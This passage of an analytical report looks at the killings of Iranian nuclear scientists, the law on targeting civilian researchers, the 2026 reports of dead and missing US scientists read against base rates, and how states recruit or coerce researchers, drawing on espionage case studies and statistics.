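Neither the killings of 2010 to 2012 nor Fakhrizadeh's death brought Iran's enrichment level down. Four years after he died, Iran was using its low-enriched uranium to make 20 and 60 per cent material far beyond its civilian needs, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024). Just before the June 2025 war, it held an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further,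 according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

The level fell only when Iran negotiated. Perkovich credits the 2015 agreement with verifiably suspending the most alarming activities. The agreement is also evidence against the fear that killings wreck diplomacy, since Iran accepted interim limits less than two years after the last killing of that period.

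Enrichment might have grown faster without the killings, so its rise does not prove that they had no effect. Enrichment can also rise after killings without being caused by them, because states are more likely to attack when a programme is advancing and talks are failing. Iran's move to 20 per cent, for example, came a month after Masoud Ali-Mohammadi died, but it also followed a long dispute over fuel for a research reactor. The timing in 2020 more strongly suggests a link, because Iran's parliament passed a law requiring 20 per cent enrichment only days after Fakhrizadeh's death. By then, though, the United States had left the nuclear agreement and Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits for more than a year.

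Nobody can say how much of any delay to Iran's nuclear programme was caused by the killing of scientists, because other things that could have slowed it were happening at the same time. Sabotage broke centrifuges, sanctions made parts harder to buy, and in 2025 Israel bombed the nuclear sites while also killing scientists.

Since June 2025 even the level of enrichment has been uncertain. The IAEA could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran had told the agency that threats and acts of aggression made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Tobey had warned of this kind of damage to inspections, but the bombing of nuclear sites probably contributed more to it than the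 deaths of scientists did.

Enrichment is also a poor measure of most of the victims' work. Only two of the eleven scientists whom Israel's military named in June 2025 had worked on centrifuges, and that work was theoretical. The killings could have set back bomb design badly without changing the amount of uranium. Progress on bomb design is secret, so outsiders rely instead on the figures that inspectors publish.

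The Amad Plan had officially ended years before the first of these deaths, which further weakens Zarka's claim that Iran would have had a bomb without the killings. A political decision may better explain why it had none.

### How shared knowledge protects people

Losing a researcher delays a project more when her skill is rare, slow to teach and needed soon. Suppose a project depends on a skill that takes three years to teach, and only one person has it. If she dies, the project may wait up to three years for a successor, or longer if nobody is left to teach one. If the project would not have needed the skill for another two years, the delay shrinks to one year.

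Suppose four people have the skill and one of them dies. The others can carry on at once. In the worst case, all four were working full time on the task that held up everything else. The remaining three would then do two and a quarter years' work in the three years it takes to train a replacement, leaving the project nine months behind. If they had time to spare, or the trainee became useful early, the delay might be only weeks.

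An attacker is also less likely to eliminate a skill if several people hold it. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt on each person's life, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The chance of eliminating the skill is one in two if one person holds it, but one in sixteen if four people do and the attempts are independent. The attempts may not be independent, however. In June 2025 Israel attacked many scientists at once, and two of the eleven, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, died in attacks on the same building.

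American officials recognised the danger of gathering experts in one place as early as 1951, when nearly two dozen people with high-level US nuclear clearances had been invited to a physics conference that Niels Bohr was hosting in Copenhagen. According to Wellerstein, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, debated how much of its work these people knew and what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked or kidnapped them. It decided to have the State Department stop them if too many of them, or too important a group, tried to go. Wellerstein does not think this happened.

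An employer can reduce the damage from losing any one researcher by having rare skills taught to several colleagues and written down as far as possible. This also weakens a hostile state's motive for an attack, provided that the state knows or suspects that the skills are shared. The employer can make this known in general terms without identifying the colleagues who could take over. But sharing doesn't protect against a state that wants to acquire the skills, because it gives that state more people to recruit or coerce. It therefore makes sense to share a skill only among the few who need it.

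### Civilian scientists in wartime

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, permits attacks on members of the enemy's armed forces whatever their job. A physicist serving in those forces is therefore a lawful target even off duty, unless he is wounded or has surrendered. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. That rule comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that neither Israel nor Iran has ratified, but most lawyers consider it binding on all states through custom.

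It is not obvious whether designing a weapon counts as taking a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, proposed a widely used test in guidance issued in 2009. An act counts only if it meets three conditions:

- it is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects
- it causes that harm directly, or forms an integral part of an operation that does
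- its purpose is to help one side at the other's expense.

The second condition is the difficult one for scientists. The ICRC takes "directly" to mean in one causal step, and it classes scientific research and weapons design as indirect unless they form part of a specific military operation. A civilian who drives ammunition to troops firing at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, but one who drives it from the factory to a port is not. On that reading, a scientist designing a weapon is even further from the fighting than the second driver.

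But the ICRC also recorded that some of the experts it consulted were unsure whether a civilian scientist would keep this protection in an extreme case where one person's expertise might decide a war. Their example was nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor who attended those meetings, builds on that doubt in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He would ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force rather than insist on a single causal step. He cites Hays Parks, a US military lawyer, who argued that scientists on vital weapons projects are civilians in name only. Parks suggested that a scientist may well be a lawful target if a government excuses them from military service because their civilian job is worth more to the war effort. Schmitt leans towards thinking that Israel's attacks on the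 scientists in June 2025 complied with the law of armed conflict, but says he lacks the facts to be sure.

Israel's official defence closely follows the ICRC's doubt. In *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026), Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that some of the dead belonged to the armed forces. It says that others, who worked for SPND, the research organisation of Iran's defence ministry, were using exceptional and necessary expertise to develop and assemble nuclear weapons for use against Israel, which could have had a pivotal effect on the conflict. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists scientists and university lecturers among the civilians killed in deliberate attacks.

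Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann side with Iran on this point in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). They accept that Fakhrizadeh may have worked as a member of the armed forces but find no confirmation that the scientists killed in 2025 did. They conclude that deliberately attacking those scientists was a war crime. They describe the American view, that key weapons scientists may be targets, as a minority position against an overwhelming consensus. That probably overstates the agreement on nuclear weapons. Schmitt recalls that the argument for treating nuclear weapons differently won a fair amount of support at the expert meetings, and the ICRC's own note records the doubts.

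The ICRC's test seems the better general rule, because a test based on importance could expose a large part of any modern workforce to attack. The law is unsettled in the hardest case, that of a scientist with decisive expertise who is assembling a nuclear weapon during a war. Whether the Iranian victims fit that description depends on intelligence that Israel has not published.

Under either approach, civilians do not become targets just because their research is useful for a weapon. Schmitt requires that they do the work in order to produce or use one. In his view, however, someone forced into weapons research would still count as taking part. Coerced scientists therefore face threats from their own government if they refuse, while an enemy may claim the right to kill them if they comply. Even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to family and neighbours must not be excessive, and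 the attacker must take feasible precautions to limit it.

### Killings and threats outside war

These rules apply only during an armed conflict. In peacetime, human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and a state may normally kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. A scientist driving to work poses no such threat, however dangerous the finished weapon might be. An attack abroad also breaches the other country's sovereignty, and the attackers can face murder charges there. Governments disagree about how far their human rights duties extend beyond their borders, but that disagreement does not make a covert killing abroad lawful.

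Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answers that an armed conflict with Iran had been under way for years before June 2025. If so, the law of armed conflict might also have governed some earlier killings. But if a long and mostly covert rivalry counts as a war, states could choose wartime rules whenever they want to kill someone. There is no such uncertainty about the fighting that began on 28 February 2026, which Just Security, a law journal, calls unequivocally an international armed conflict.

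Whether a state may go to war at all is a separate question under the UN Charter. Marko Milanovic, as summarised by the Israel Democracy Institute, considers the June 2025 attack almost certainly illegal because it was not self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends it as a response to an imminent attack. A person can be a lawful target even in an unlawful war, as Just Security explains when discussing strikes on Iran's leaders.

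The law on warnings has had less attention. A private threat to kill someone is a crime in most countries, even if no one carries it out. In wartime, the 1977 protocol prohibits threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Israel could argue that it sent its June 2025 messages to keep scientists away from weapons work. That argument is weaker for messages that reached people who had no part in it.

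### The moral dispute

In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Hecker and Milani call attacks and threats against scientists morally indefensible, whoever is behind them. They argue that reducing nuclear danger requires experts from different countries to work together, and that killing them makes this harder. This argument is partly about consequences, so someone who believed that a killing would prevent a nuclear attack could reject it.

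Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the Iranian scientists were legitimate targets because they were helping a government that has called for Israel's elimination acquire the means to carry it out. He added that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the Manhattan Project's scientists. That is probably true, but what wartime Germany would have done is a poor guide to what is permissible. His first argument also depends on what each scientist was doing, and Podvig asked where the killing would stop, since physics students might one day join a programme too.

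Wellerstein worries most about imitation, because any state can adopt a method its rivals have used. He asks what would happen if bombs started going off around Los Alamos and Livermore, the American weapons laboratories, and writes that if he worked on nuclear weapons, he would petition his own government to denounce such killings.

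## Were the deaths of US scientists reported in 2026 a campaign?

In March and April 2026, newspapers and social media users linked the deaths and disappearances of Americans connected with nuclear and aerospace work, and some concluded that a hostile state was responsible. The public evidence does not support that conclusion, although several cases remain unexplained.

### How ten names became thirteen

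Interest grew after William Neil McCasland, a retired major general who once commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory, walked out of his home in Albuquerque, New Mexico, on 27 February and did not return. People looked for similar cases, and by 11 April the *Daily Mail* was reporting a tenth. On 20 April the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the Defense Department for a briefing on "at least ten individuals" and sent similar requests to the FBI, the Energy Department and NASA. The committee called the reports unconfirmed, and its footnotes cite the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post* for the names, so its letters add no independent support for the theory.

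The four agencies had until 27 April to reply. By then the list had reached 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Deadline Passes With No FBI Answers*. Eric Burlison, the Republican who signed the letters with the committee's chairman, James Comer, had added a former Air Force intelligence officer and a physicist who studied anti-gravity. These additions extended the committee's list, which had originally begun in 2023, back to 2021. The FBI was separately reviewing the death of another anti-gravity researcher.

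Other counts differ. Tuquero (2026), in *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists*, traced 14 names for PolitiFact. Lubin, in *12 científicos en EE. UU. han muerto o desaparecido*, counted 12, including a UFO researcher who died on 20 April, when the story was already famous.

### What the agencies reported

The Defense Department told the committee that it had no active national security investigation of any missing person who had held a clearance and worked on special access programmes, its most tightly restricted projects. That statement does not cover the dead or anyone who worked outside those programmes. NASA said more broadly that nothing related to the agency indicated a national security threat. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Fox News that his department's inquiry had not found "anything alarming yet", as Fortune (2026) reported on 19 April.

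On 16 April, a government source told CBS News that the FBI was not treating the cases as a suspicious pattern (*FBI investigating deaths and disappearances of staff at secretive government laboratories*), but by 21 April the bureau was leading the search for connections. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the White House had asked for the review, according to Phillips (2026) in *FBI to deliver ‘final report’ on missing scientists ‘shortly’ amid growing scrutiny*. The change is therefore poor evidence that investigators had found something new.

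IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link* reported that the bureau had found no evidence of organised wrongdoing but was still investigating. In late April Patel promised a report "in short order". President Trump, who had earlier called the matter "pretty serious stuff", said on 30 April that there was "not much of a connection" so far and also promised a full report, according to LatestLY. Only the Defense Department had replied substantively by the committee's deadline. In late August the Spanish broadcaster laSexta's *Paco Jiménez comparte la última hora de la extraña desaparición* still described the FBI as investigating. These official statements are all interim, and a full report could revise them.

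Comer told Fox News before sending the letters that it was "very unlikely that this is a coincidence". A few days later, he named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as possible suspects but allowed that the cases might be a coincidence, according to Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* (2026). James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the same committee, supported an investigation but doubted that anyone had coordinated the deaths. He pointed out that the United States has thousands of nuclear experts, so a foreign enemy could not do much damage to its nuclear programme by attacking ten people.

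### How the cases differ

Two people on the list were shot dead by different men. Nuno Loureiro, who led a fusion research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, died in December 2025. Investigators say Claudio Neves Valente, who had studied with him in Portugal, shot him two days after killing two students at Brown University. Valente then killed himself. Authorities told reporters that he had described decades-old grudges in videos, although Tuquero notes that the Justice Department released no motive.

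Carl Grillmair, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, died in February 2026 after being shot. By April, a man had been charged with his murder. Axios calls the suspect a neighbour, but *At least 10 people tied to sensitive US research have died* (Chen, Stambaugh and Boyette) cites a local report that police did not believe the suspect knew Grillmair. Neither account connects the shooting with Grillmair's work, which included the search for water on planets outside our solar system.

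Illness may explain the earliest death on the committee's list. Michael Hicks, who studied comets and asteroids, had left NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory the year before he died. The cause is not public, but a relative told CNN that he had known medical problems and that she saw no connection with the other cases. Massachusetts authorities did not suspect foul play in the death of a drug company researcher who had gone missing after a bereavement.

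Sources agree less about how the former intelligence officer died. Burlison called the death a suspicious suicide because the officer had been due to give an interview about UFOs within two weeks, while the *New York Post* later reported an accidental overdose. No cause of death is public for two others, a space researcher and the anti-gravity physicist whom Burlison added. Families often keep a cause of death private, so its absence doesn't necessarily suggest secrecy.

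The disappearances are harder to explain. Monica Reza, an aerospace engineer, vanished while hiking near Los Angeles in June 2025. Four people disappeared in New Mexico between May 2025 and February 2026. They were McCasland, two people from Los Alamos National Laboratory (a retired construction foreman and an administrative assistant), and a property custodian for a nuclear weapons contractor. Police reported no sign of foul play in the cases of McCasland and the two Los Alamos workers. Searchers have since found the administrative assistant's remains, and laSexta reported that an autopsy, apparently hers, did not explain the circumstances of the death.

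McCasland's wife thought it unlikely that anyone had abducted him to get "very dated secrets", since he had retired from the Air Force almost 13 years earlier. In October a former intelligence officer linked him to an alleged plan to prepare the public for revelations about UFOs. IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientist's UFO Links Fuel New Allegations* (2026) described those claims as disputed and unverified.

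Relatives have had to deal with such theories while grieving or searching. The family of the anti-gravity researcher whose death the FBI was reviewing asked people to remember that "scientists die also" and not to make too much of the death.

### How many deaths to expect

The total of thirteen deaths and disappearances means little unless we know how many people could have ended up on the list. News Ghana cites unnamed security analysts who say more than 700,000 people hold top-secret clearances in the US aerospace and nuclear sectors. This is not an official count, so it can only illustrate the scale.

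At the recent national rate of roughly 5 homicides per 100,000 people a year, these 700,000 people would suffer 35 homicides a year, or 140 in four years. Their real rate is probably lower, because cleared workers have steady jobs and have passed background checks. But even a rate of one per 100,000 a year would mean 28 homicides in four years.

Some readers may think this group is too broad. A much smaller one is the staff of the laboratories and sites at the centre of the story, who number more than 20,000 in total, according to CBS News. The table shows how many deaths to expect in each group over four years.

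| Size of group | Homicides at 5 per 100,000 a year | Homicides at 1 per 100,000 a year | Deaths from all causes at 200 per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 140 | 28 | 5,600 |
| 20,000 | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 160 |

The death rate for all causes is also an assumption, and it is low for a workforce that includes people in their fifties and sixties. Even at that rate, about 40 people in the smaller group would die each year without any foreign state being involved.

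The right group is probably larger than either of these. The administrative assistant had no high-level clearance, according to her family. Loureiro and Grillmair worked at universities, and the drug researcher had no obvious connection with nuclear weapons or rockets. If these people qualified, many other scientists and laboratory employees would also have qualified if they had died in unusual circumstances.

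The arithmetic is less useful for the disappearances, because it would need a separate rate for adults in this workforce who vanish and stay missing. The cluster in New Mexico is partly explained by the presence of Los Alamos, Sandia National Laboratories and Kirtland Air Force Base. Any list of people with links to nuclear work will include many who live in the state. But four disappearances in ten months are more unusual than the total number of deaths, and they give investigators a better reason to look for a connection.

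None of this rules out a campaign. If a state had killed five of the 700,000, nobody would notice the difference in the total. The calculation shows only that the number of deaths is not evidence of one. (Employers who monitor staff for rare acts of betrayal get false alarms for the same reason.)

### Choosing the names afterwards

Investigators testing whether an occupation is unusually dangerous should decide whom to count before looking at who died. They might take everyone who held a certain clearance at certain laboratories on 1 January 2022, count the deaths and disappearances over the next four years, and compare the result with that for similar workers elsewhere.

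The compilers of this list started with a striking case and looked for others like it, using a looser idea of similarity as they went. They moved from a missing general to a missing engineer, then to scientists who had died at home, then to support staff, and finally to people who had studied anti-gravity. They left out the thousands of people in the same jobs who were alive and well. Shields, in *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists*, attributes the theory largely to base-rate neglect, which means judging a run of events without asking how common such events are.

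It is easy to find connections between people on a list. Ten people make 45 possible pairs. If any two people in a field have a one in twenty chance of having shared an employer, a base or a funding programme, the chance that at least one pair has such a link is about 90 per cent, treating the pairs as independent. Fourteen people make 91 pairs, and the expected number of links is between four and five.

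The committee's letter, for example, repeats a report that Reza and McCasland had a "close professional connection" through Air Force-funded research in the early 2000s. Axios found no evidence that they had worked together on any project. Even if they had, it would not be surprising, since two senior people in aerospace materials and Air Force research could easily have met through work.

The sociologist Robert Bartholomew calls the public reaction apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful links between unrelated events. He warned that people are more prone to it when authority figures suggest foul play, according to IBTimes UK's *Missing Scientists Mystery Hits Deadline Day* (2026). His warning is a fair criticism of Comer's first statement, but only the facts of each case can show whether the events are related.

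### What would point to a real campaign

Evidence helps to distinguish a campaign from a coincidence only if it would be much more likely in one case than in the other. The attacks on Iranian scientists are a useful comparison because Israel has openly claimed the killings of June 2025.

**Shared projects** are a good sign of a campaign because a state that wants to stop a weapon has reason to target the people working on it. Joseph Rodgers, a nuclear specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told CBS News that he would be more suspicious if all the Americans had worked on one project or weapons system. Tuquero found no evidence that nearly all the Americans had been colleagues, and Axios found no sign that the three scientists from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had shared projects. By contrast, nine of the eleven Iranians whom Israel named in June 2025 had worked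 on the Amad Plan.

**A common method** also matters, especially one that clearly shows intent to kill. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers in Iran used bombs and guns against particular scientists, so investigators only had to ask who was responsible. In most of the American cases, nobody has shown that another person was involved. The closest thing to a common feature is that several of the missing left their phones behind, but people who leave voluntarily may do that too.

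**Prior threats** would be strong evidence of a campaign, particularly if several people had received similar ones. Israel, for example, sent warnings to many Iranian scientists during the June 2025 war. None of the officials or relatives quoted by CBS News or by Chen and colleagues described a threat to anyone on the American list. This is some evidence against a campaign, but people who receive threats may keep them secret.

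**A state with a motive** is the easiest test to pass, since the United States has several hostile rivals. It is harder to say what a state would gain from these particular deaths. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, acknowledged that Iran might come to mind because its own scientists have been killed. But he argued that Iran could achieve nothing strategic by killing 10 or 20 of the thousands of American nuclear scientists.

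His argument does not cover revenge, which can be a motive even if the victim's programme carries on unharmed. But a state seeking revenge would probably want its enemy to know who was responsible, which an apparent illness or a hiker's disappearance would not reveal. Revenge also does not explain why anyone would target a retired construction foreman.

**Intelligence reporting** could settle the question if it included intercepted orders, payments or an agent's account. For the attacks of June 2025, the public has even stronger evidence in the attacker's own claim of responsibility. Captured documents also connect several of the victims with weapons work, although the documents come from Israel. US agencies have published nothing comparable about the American cases. They may be withholding evidence, but a government that believed a foreign state was killing its scientists would have good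 reason to warn the others.

These tests have to be applied to each person separately, in Iran as well as in the United States. The Iranian record includes a possible industrial accident and several reported victims with no known link to the nuclear weapons organisations. Lists of a real campaign's victims can also include unrelated people, so proof that a state killed one person on the American list would not show that it killed the others.

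## How do states recruit and coerce researchers?

Few people known to have spied for a foreign state were forced to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Coercion was the sole or main motive for only five. Most of the others wanted money, put another country or cause first, or resented their employer. But all 209 were American citizens, so the figures are a poor guide to the risk that a government will coerce a researcher whose parents live under its rule.

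### How a recruitment develops

Counterintelligence services usually divide recruitment into stages: spotting a useful person, assessing them, building trust, asking for information and handling them as a source. Herbig describes one case in enough detail to follow each stage. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman born in Taiwan, worked for an official in China and developed two sources with American defence jobs. Neither source was a laboratory scientist, but both had expertise to sell, and Kuo approached them much as a recruiter might approach a researcher.

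A recruiter first looks for someone who has access to sensitive work or may gain it. Kuo met James Fondren, a recently retired Air Force officer with expertise on Asia, at the country club they both belonged to. Researchers can be even easier to find, because anyone can read publications, conference programmes and networking sites. At this point, the researcher may notice nothing more than a message from a stranger who knows their work well but is vague about who recommended them.

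The recruiter then tries to learn what the person wants and worries about. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst whom Kuo met at a party in 2006, was thinking about retirement and hoped for a lucrative consulting job. A researcher may notice that a new acquaintance asks more about their salary, prospects and frustrations than about their research, and shares little about himself or herself.

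Recruiters often build trust through favours. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there. He invited Fondren to China, where the two men played golf with Kuo's contact. According to an analysis cited by Herbig, this works because people who accept a favour feel they owe one in return, often without thinking about it. The warning sign is generosity that the giver's business does not explain. Colleagues may hear about the trips, or notice that someone has become reluctant to talk about a friend.

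Requests can grow so gradually that a person never makes a clear decision to spy. Kuo first asked Bergersen for open reports and later for restricted or classified ones. He had Fondren write opinion papers, at $800 to $1,500 each, for a supposed academic friend in Hong Kong. Fondren wrote 30 between 1997 and 2008, which would have earned him at most $45,000. After Fondren returned to government in 2001, the contact in China demanded better material, and some of the papers contained classified information. Kuo told both men that their work was going to Taiwan, and Bergersen believed him. A researcher can watch for requests that each go slightly further, and for a client who pays for published knowledge but keeps asking about unpublished work.

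Once information is flowing, the handler has to keep the source calm as well as productive. Sources can come to depend on the one person who knows their secret. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, complained to his handlers when they failed to answer him: "I hate silence." By this stage the source usually knows they are spying, so the useful warning signs are those that colleagues can see, such as copying files without a work reason, taking an interest in projects outside one's job and leaving foreign contacts off a disclosure form. Innocent people do all of these things too, so the signs justify asking questions but not making an accusation.

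The FBI came across Kuo while investigating another Chinese operation, and looked into Fondren because it happened to arrest Kuo at Fondren's house. There is no sign that a colleague's report exposed Kuo's sources. Bergersen pleaded guilty and received 57 months in prison. A court convicted Fondren at trial and sentenced him to three years. Kuo pleaded guilty, and a judge later cut his sentence from more than 15 years to five, partly because he had helped prosecute Fondren.

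Many spies never go through these stages. Of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, who began spying in 1990 or later, 60 per cent volunteered. Family or friends recruited two in five of the rest, and foreign intelligence services recruited the others, about a quarter of the whole group. Training staff to be wary of strangers would therefore not have helped in most of these cases.

### What motivates people who spy

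Accounts of espionage often sort motives under the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the scheme to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1979. It was a practitioner's summary and, unlike Herbig's categories, has no separate place for grievance. The table lists each person once, under their only or strongest motive.

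| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties, including ideology | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Pleasing someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Money was the main motive for about half of them, yet few earned much. In the most recent group, 68 per cent received nothing. Across the whole period, half of those who went unpaid were caught before they could deliver anything, and another quarter did not want payment. Money can also matter as a sign of success. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, wanted $50,000 to pay his debts, but later said that the money mattered to him as proof that he was not a failure. An employer who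 looks only for debt could miss someone who is disappointed with their career.

Ego is seldom anyone's main motive, so it looks unimportant in the table. When Herbig counts secondary motives too, a wish for recognition appears in 18 of the 67 most recent cases, compared with 2 of the first 68. Grievance appears in 20 of the recent cases. Both may matter a good deal in research, where people compete for credit and can receive flattering invitations from anywhere.

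Coercion remains rare even on this broader count, at 11 of 209 people, or about 5 per cent. Herbig gives two reasons for its decline. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could once threaten the relatives of people living in the West, but those governments fell. Blackmail over homosexuality also lost much of its force as American law and attitudes changed.

These figures probably understate how often states try to coerce people. The data omit people who reported a threat at once, and so committed no offence, and people whom investigators failed to catch. The study also leaves out foreign citizens, such as the Chinese woman who carried documents for Kuo. It would therefore exclude a researcher on a work visa with close family in Iran or Russia, who may be much easier to threaten. There may be some error in the other direction, since a spy who has been caught has reason to exaggerate the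 pressure they were under. Herbig's coders tried to allow for this but had only public sources.

### Scientists who offered their knowledge

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both volunteered valuable information about the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and approached Soviet intelligence that year. He kept passing information from Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and from Britain after the war. He took very little money. British security officials had received reports of his communism but cleared him for secret work anyway.

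Decrypted Soviet messages eventually led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, of which he served nine. In his confession he described keeping his mind in two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his work for the Soviet Union. His colleagues had trusted him, and his friendship with them may have been sincere.

Hall was 18 when he joined Los Alamos. In the autumn of 1944, on leave in New York, he and a friend looked for a Soviet representative who would accept his information. He later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages. Prosecutors never charged him, and his role became widely known only in the 1990s.

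Soviet officials had two sources who did not know about each other, so they could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

Fuchs and Hall spied without anyone having to befriend them, study their debts or offer them a consultancy. Their political views might have been a weak clue, because many other Los Alamos scientists worried about what a nuclear monopoly would lead to, and nearly all of them kept the secret. An employer who treated such worries as a sign of disloyalty would have suspected a large part of the laboratory, and might have taught staff to hide their doubts.

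A. Q. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist at an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment consortium. In 1974 he helped translate secret documents about centrifuges, which gave him access to far more than his job required. After India tested a nuclear device that May, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon led its enrichment work. He took centrifuge designs with him, but he also knew which companies could make the parts and how the parts worked together, and locking up the documents would not have protected that knowledge.

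One of Khan's colleagues, Frits Veerman, noticed secret centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and told his managers, who did not act. Veerman later lost his job. The firm eventually moved Khan to less sensitive work, but by then he had seen most of what he needed. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not properly received the summons. Khan, who died in 2021, denied stealing anything.

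### What the American figures measure

The most detailed recent figures on approaches to people in sensitive work come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at American companies and universities that do classified work. Its report for fiscal 2025, published in September 2026, identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology. The agency drew these from more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). The number of incidents and the number of reports moved in opposite directions, as IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) notes.

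| | Previous report | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-contact reports | About 32,000 | More than 22,000 |
| Incidents identified | More than 2,700 | About 2,900 |
| Incidents per 100 reports | About 8 | About 13 |

The numbers of suspicious-contact reports and incidents can diverge because a contractor may report an odd email that turns out to be harmless, and several contractors may report the same sender. DCSA's analysts identify an incident only when they decide that a foreign entity was probably seeking something sensitive. If analysts had accepted the same share of reports as the year before, they would have identified only about 1,900 incidents in fiscal 2025. Either contractors sent in fewer poor reports, or analysts accepted more of those they received.

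Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* compares three years of these reports but gives no reason for the fall. The kind of approach may have changed. In the previous report, the most common method was sending résumés to cleared companies, at 28 per cent (DCSA, 2026). One applicant can send the same résumé to dozens of companies, so a drop in such mailings could eliminate many reports but few incidents. Contractors may also have reported fewer of the approaches they received, which would be worrying.

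The agency's judgement of what counts as serious also varies. In August 2025 its director, David Cattler, said there had been more than 32,000 reports the previous year, 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* quotes another official who put credible reports at 4,000 or 5,000 out of 30,000 a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DCSA's computer system lacks the tools to identify risks and regional trends easily. A rise of about 7 per cent in incidents is too small to be good evidence that foreign approaches became more common.

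The change in methods may be more informative. Incidents that DCSA classes as exploitation of experts rose from 21 per cent of the total in the previous report to 28 per cent, or roughly 800, in fiscal 2025. They include requests for consultations and peer reviews, and invitations to conferences. However, the agency identified commercial entities as the most common collectors in several regions, so many of these approaches may have come from companies acting for themselves. The figures also do not show how many experts gave anything away.

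### Approaches through ordinary work

**Paid consulting** is well documented. Fondren's papers are one example, and New Zealand's security service has described similar arrangements. Consulting suits a recruiter because experts routinely sell advice legitimately and the first questions can be harmless.

**False recruiters** offer work, or the prospect of it. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, set up a fake consultancy to find Americans who would write reports for Chinese intelligence. He pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 and received 14 months in prison. Ward & Berry's *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* reports that officials at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center have warned that foreign services are using fake job offers to build relationships with contractors and former government employees. The warning is a reason for staff at nuclear organisations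 to check who is offering them a job, but Yeo's case is better evidence that the method works.

**Conference invitations** can bring an expert into a setting that the host controls. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, helped arrange for an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of aircraft engines, to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The engineer later cooperated with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2021, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The journalist Daniel Golden reported in 2017 that the CIA had staged conferences abroad so that its officers could meet Iranian nuclear scientists and urge them to defect.

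**Talent programmes** offer researchers money, laboratories and jobs if they move abroad or work part of the year for a foreign institution. Many countries compete for scientists this way, so taking part is not evidence of spying. The risk comes from secret obligations or a contract that conflicts with the researcher's main job. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his links with a Chinese programme and of tax offences. He had denied the charges, and prosecutors did not accuse him of spying. A month later, prosecutors dropped a case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom they had accused of concealing ties to China.

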